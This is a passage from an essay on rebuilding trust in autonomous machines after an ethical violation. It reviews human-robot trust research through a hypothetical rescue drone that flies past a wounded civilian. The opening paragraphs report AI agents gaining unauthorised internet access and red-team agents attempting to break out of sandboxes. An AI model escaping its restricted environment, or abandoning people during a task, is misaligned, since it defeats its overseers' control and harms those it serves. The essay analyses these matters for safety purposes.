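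Neither company returned authority smoothly. In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents after finding further incidents, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. The restriction is to last until the company is confident that it can control and track the agents. Reducing the agents' autonomy was sensible, but "confident" is a poor condition for restoring it, because two careful people could disagree about whether the same results met it.

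OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. For the drone, an outside tester should rerun the tests after a repair before signing off.

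On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause that no incident had prompted. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

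A minimum period like this protects a team from pressure to decide too soon, and a drone could have one too. But six weeks without an incident are not evidence that anything has changed, so the end of the period should only determine when the team looks at the test results.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a stricter arrangement for AI developers. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would be notified and pause related work too. They would resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. Rescue services that fly the same drone could likewise all restrict it after one of them reports a violation. They could also share the testing. Ten services that each staged 300 different cases would together have the 3,000 they need for the fourth step, provided all their drones ran the same software.

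## Whether trust can be lost completely or only reduced

The conditions for returning authority assume that the operator will eventually accept the results. But some operators may still feel that their trust in the drone is gone after 3,000 clean cases and an outside tester's signature. Saying that trust is "gone" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

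| What "trust is gone" can mean | How it might apply to the flood operator |
|---|---|
| A score at the bottom of a scale | They answer "not at all" when a survey asks how much they trust the drone |
| Refusal to rely on the machine for anything | They leave it in its case and search on foot |
| Refusal in one kind of decision | They let it map the valley but not decide about a casualty |
| A loss that no later conduct reverses | They trust it less than before the flood, however well it performs |

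A trust score at the bottom of the scale may not last or change what the operator does. After reading the log, the operator might give the drone the lowest possible score and still launch it the next morning because they have no other. A month later, when they are less angry, the score might be back near the middle. A permanent loss can also be small. If trust falls from 8 out of 10 to 6 and stays there, the operator still trusts the drone with most of its work.

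Operators can also refuse to rely on a machine without losing any trust in it. A service that buys a better drone may never fly the old one again. Webb and Hunt would permanently reserve some morally sensitive decisions for people, so an operator following their approach would withhold those decisions even from a drone with a perfect record.

### Why some trust usually survives

Trust in a machine covers several tasks and qualities, and one act rarely discredits all of them. The operator knows that the drone's camera identified the civilian correctly and that its navigation worked, so they can lose confidence in the drone's integrity and still rely on it to map a valley. Members of Textor's focus groups similarly still felt able to trust an unethical teammate with tasks.

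A small experiment at the University of Southern Denmark suggests the same thing. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) describes how a small humanoid robot, secretly controlled by a person, violated people's trust and then tried to repair it. Moral trust fell significantly after the violation (p = .003), but the change in performance trust was not quite significant (p = .07). The researchers had to discard 10 of the 24 participants because of technical problems with the robot. With only 14 people left, the non-significant result is weak evidence that the violation left performance trust unchanged.

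In Guo and Yang's Beta model, predicted trust can approach zero but never reach it, because the formula never removes the credit for good experiences. This limit comes from the formula and is not a finding about people.

Confidence in a machine's ability may also be little comfort to someone who doubts its integrity. The flood crew's faith in the camera makes the drone's conduct more disturbing, because it implies that the drone detected the civilian and flew on. A capable machine with bad priorities can do more harm than an incompetent one. The operator may therefore trust the drone with almost everything and still have no trust in its decisions about wounded strangers.

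### Distrust as a separate state

If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, an operator's trust can fall no lower than complete distrust. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed instead that people can trust and distrust the same party at the same time, because relationships have many sides. They defined trust as a confident expectation of good conduct and distrust as a confident expectation of harmful conduct. An operator could be sure that the drone will find the hikers and equally sure that it will abandon a stranger.

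Schoorman, Mayer and Davis rejected this separation in 2007, arguing that distrust and a complete lack of trust are the same thing. If they are right, every good search that raises trust must also reduce distrust. If the two are separate, a hundred successful searches could raise the operator's trust without changing their expectation of harm. Repair would then require addressing that expectation directly, for example by testing the drone's new priorities or adding a monitor that stops it from leaving anyone.

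The operator's mixed feelings don't prove that distrust is separate from trust, however. The operator could have high trust in the drone's searching and none in its treatment of strangers, and a single trust scale for each task would describe that. Lewicki and his co-authors would have stronger support if people both trusted and distrusted a machine over the same decision.

### Trust after a lie

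In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) tested whether trust between people recovers after a partner behaves badly, and whether lying affects that recovery. They had 262 people, almost all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with an anonymous partner. In each round, players received $6 and could keep it or pass it to their partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return.

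The partner was fictitious and treated every player the same way, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Half the players also received false promises to return $12 before the first two rounds. Before the third round, some players received an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

Without the earlier lies, trust recovered well. A promise sped up the recovery, raising the share of players who passed their money in the third round by 58 percentage points, but honest conduct alone eventually restored trust just as much. The apology made no significant difference. The lies made the promise considerably less effective at first, and they also reduced how far trust seemed likely to recover.

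Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a curve to the players' decisions and extended it to estimate how often they would pass the money in the long run. These percentages come from the earnings the curve predicts.

| Message before the third round | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Promise | 90% | 60% |
| Apology | 92% | 58% |
| Promise and apology | 86% | 73% |

Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". By their figures, however, deceived players who received no further message would still pass the money about half the time. The estimated loss of 37 percentage points is uncertain, with a rough 95% range from 4 to 70. The loss looks smaller among players who received both a promise and an apology, but the experiment could not establish that the messages reduced it.

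The flood drone did not lie, since it sent no message about the civilian. A false denial afterwards, or an earlier claim by the developer that the drone always reports casualties, would make the case more like the game. Schweitzer and colleagues expected a lie to do lasting harm because it makes the bad act look intentional. If that applies to machines, a false account of the flood could prevent trust from recovering when it otherwise might have, though a game between people over a few dollars is fairly indirect evidence.

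### Three mistakes and a three-minute outage

The claim that people eventually stop trusting a robot often comes from Esterwood and Robert's warehouse experiment, in which a robot never fully regained its perceived trustworthiness after three errors. Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!* reports that the experiment had 240 participants. According to Esterwood, denials were consistently the least effective response, while apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well.

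Accounts of this result differ on how much trust was lost. In a University of Michigan news release, Robert concluded that trust "cannot be fully restored" after three violations and repairs, while Esterwood warned that robots could lose a person's trust beyond recovery. Safety+Health's *'Three strikes'* reported that participants had "lost trust in the robot" and that none of its attempts to regain it worked.

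In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) count any rise in trust above its level just after the violation as repair, and a return to its earlier level as complete repair. If trust in a robot falls from 6 to 3 and then rises to 5, most of the lost trust has been repaired. The warehouse experiment found that repair was incomplete, but a good deal of trust may still have remained.

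A participant in another experiment made a much stronger claim: "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024), 22 people, nearly all of them members of the public, checked a space for gas leaks after an imaginary fire. Two small wheeled robots, which experimenters secretly drove, helped them inspect damaged pipes. For half the participants, including the one quoted, both robots stopped answering calls for three minutes. That participant also remarked that they would have been dead in a real gas leak.

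Most interviewees disagreed and thought that good communication or an explanation could repair trust. One would go back only to "half trust", because they now knew that the robot could suddenly stop responding for a long time. That is a reasonable adjustment to new information, and the loss of trust may be permanent without being close to total.

Some participants saw a moral fault in the outage, although it was a technical failure. One thought the robots were being selfish, and another began to question their integrity after three or four unanswered calls. Ratings of the robots' integrity also worsened relative to those in the group that had no outage. A rescue team that leaves a technical fault unexplained may therefore also have to deal with doubts about the machine's priorities.

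Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) analysed the same experiment in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*. Among people who experienced the outage, average trust fell from 73.3% to 60.5%. The fall was not statistically significant, though trust ended well below the 81.1% in the other group. The average could conceal a few total losses. In a group of 11, two people losing all their trust and nine losing none would produce almost the same fall. But the participant who said there was no trust left was describing a feeling just after a ten-minute task and was not asked again later, so the study does not show whether that feeling lasted.

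### Whether these studies could detect a total or permanent loss

None of the experiments lasted long enough to show that a loss of trust is permanent. After the outage, participants had an average of about two and a half minutes with working robots. Players in the money game had seen four honest rounds before their last decision. In the warehouse, people processed only ten boxes with the robot. Chen and colleagues measured trust in an AI doctor three times within one online session. With more time, people might forgive a machine or become more convinced that they should avoid it.

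The scales also make it hard to identify zero trust. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that, for example, the AI doctor seemed trustworthy. Someone might choose 1 because they have no reason to trust it, or because they expect it to harm them. If it then does something worse, their score can't fall any further.

The 14-item questionnaire in the gas-leak experiment gives a score from 0% to 100%, where zero would mean that the person expected almost nothing good of the robot. The flood operator could expect the drone to work properly 95% of the time and still refuse to let it decide about a casualty, so someone with a high average score could have completely lost trust in the machine to make the decision that matters most.

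Behavior is more revealing, but averages can mislead there too. A long-run estimate of 52% could mean that everyone would pass the money about half the time, or that about half the players would always pass it and the rest never would. Players who never passed it again would, in practice, have lost their trust, even if the group's average looked good.

Refusing to rely on a machine can also make a loss of trust permanent by cutting off new evidence. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot*, Esterwood warned that people may never give an improved robot the chance to do better. An operator who leaves the drone in its case will not see it stop for anyone, and so has no reason to change their opinion. Schweitzer and colleagues avoided this problem by telling players what the partner would have returned, even when the players kept their money. They acknowledged that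 this favoured recovery, and that trust may recover less where people can walk away.

A rescue service can similarly show the operator how the drone behaves in staged searches. If the operator's trust begins to recover, the seemingly permanent loss was at least partly due to a lack of evidence. If it doesn't recover after many relevant searches, the operator may doubt the tests or object to the drone for reasons no test can address.

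### The same drone, a new one or the same maker

A person who has done wrong remains the same person after an apology or a training course, whereas a developer can replace the software that led to a drone's act, the aircraft, or both. None of these experiments tested how people respond to a retrained or replaced teammate, but we can work out what an operator would have reason to doubt in each case.

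| Aircraft | Software | What the operator has reason to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Corrected | Whether the correction works |
| New | Unchanged | The same priorities as before |
| New | New, from the same developer | Whether the developer has learned from the flood |
| New | New, from a different developer | Everything the crew has not yet seen it do |

An operator who judged by appearance would get the first two rows the wrong way round. They might avoid the scratched drone that left the civilian, although its software now makes it stop for wounded people, and welcome a shiny replacement that would fly past the next wounded person. This is a realistic worry because people can see personalities in practically identical machines. The two robots in the gas-leak search had the same hardware, but some participants thought one was faster or more dependable than the other.

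Whether the corrected drone is still "the same teammate" depends on why someone is asking. The software matters much more than the aircraft for predicting what the drone will do. Neither matters for deciding who owes the civilian an explanation, because the people who designed and approved the drone are still responsible after an update. The operator may feel uneasy around the aircraft involved in the violation. The service could respect that feeling by assigning them another one, as long as nobody treats the change of aircraft as a repair.

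Replacing the drone's software removes a reason to expect harm, but does not by itself give the operator a reason to expect good conduct. The operator should treat the new priorities much as they would a new colleague's, without the old suspicion or the trust they had before the flood. They can still rely on the drone's record of detecting people if the update did not change that part of the software.

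The operator's remaining doubts may be about the machine's maker. In the gas-leak search, one participant trusted the robots at first because they trusted the people who build such machines, and another because they thought a university was unlikely to run the trial if it expected the robots to fail. Webb and Hunt also expect people who meet an unfamiliar robot to draw on their past dealings with its provider, such as a fire service. If a developer loses an operator's confidence, the operator may therefore start out trusting its next drone less than they first trusted the previous one.

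In that case, the operator needs to see the drone fly well, but also needs to know how the developer found the fault, whether it told other customers, and who checked the correction. An operator who says they will never trust the drone again may still be willing to work with a similar machine from another company.

### How far distrust spreads

Webb and colleagues suggest that future experiments should measure both trust in each robot and trust in the group. They take this distinction from David Keller and Stephen Rice, who called the two "component-specific" and "system-wide" trust. The pull-down effect, in which one unreliable machine lowers trust in the whole group, is a fall in system-wide trust.

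In the gas-leak search, when one robot failed to respond, participants most often began by calling the other, which suggests that their doubts did not immediately extend to both. But the second robot was out of contact too, as participants soon found, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept trusting a robot that was still working. Milivojevic and colleagues concluded that people saw the robots both as individuals and as a single system, and planned to study the distinction in larger teams.

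After an ethical violation, distrust, like restrictions, should apply to the machines that share the cause. If the software caused the violation, the crew should distrust a drone of a different shape that runs the same version much more than an identical-looking drone that ranks its goals differently. If an unclear order caused it, the crew should worry about any machine that receives orders from the same planner. People cannot see software or remember every order, so a label on each drone showing its software version and current restrictions would help them tell which machines to distrust.

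Distrust could also spread to every product from that developer or to autonomous machines in general. These experiments offer little evidence about whether it does, because participants answered questions about the machines in front of them.

### Following operators for six months

Researchers would need to follow operators for months to tell these kinds of loss apart, let them make real choices about what to delegate, and replace the drone for some of them. For example, rescue volunteers could run a simulated search every two weeks for six months. In the third session, the drone would leave a wounded person behind to save time. A comparison group would see no violation.

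The researchers would then divide the other volunteers into four groups. One would keep the same drone, one would get corrected software in the same aircraft, one would get the old software in a new aircraft, and one would get both changes. Everyone would know which they had. For the rest of the study, the drone would encounter only cases that both versions of the software handle well, so it would behave the same way in every group. Any difference in trust between the groups would come from what people believed about the aircraft and the software.

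In each session, volunteers would choose a teammate separately for mapping the area, searching for the missing people and making decisions about casualties. They could choose their own drone, another from the same developer, one from a different developer, or a human colleague who takes longer and reduces their payment. These choices would show whether they rejected their own drone for every task or only for decisions about casualties, and whether they also distrusted other drones from the same developer or from a different one.

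The researchers could also vary how much of their payment volunteers must give up to choose the human. A volunteer who would give up 5% to avoid the drone has some doubts about it, while one who gives up the whole payment every time has practically no trust left in it for that task. This would distinguish between people who had all chosen the lowest score on a questionnaire. Asking volunteers separately how much good and how much harm they expected from the same decision would help test whether distrust is more than a lack of trust.

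Half the volunteers in each group would also see what the drone would have done whenever they chose not to use it. If trust recovered only in this half, the lasting loss among the other volunteers would be due largely to not having seen how the drone would have acted.

A six-month study cannot prove that a loss of trust is permanent. But if people saw the drone behave well over repeated sessions, and their willingness to use it still held steady well below the comparison group's for the last three months, that would be much better evidence of a lasting loss than a curve fitted to a few rounds of a game. Rescue services could follow real crews for years at little cost, because they can see from a drone's logs which decisions people delegate to it. They would also have to record whether another drone was available each time.
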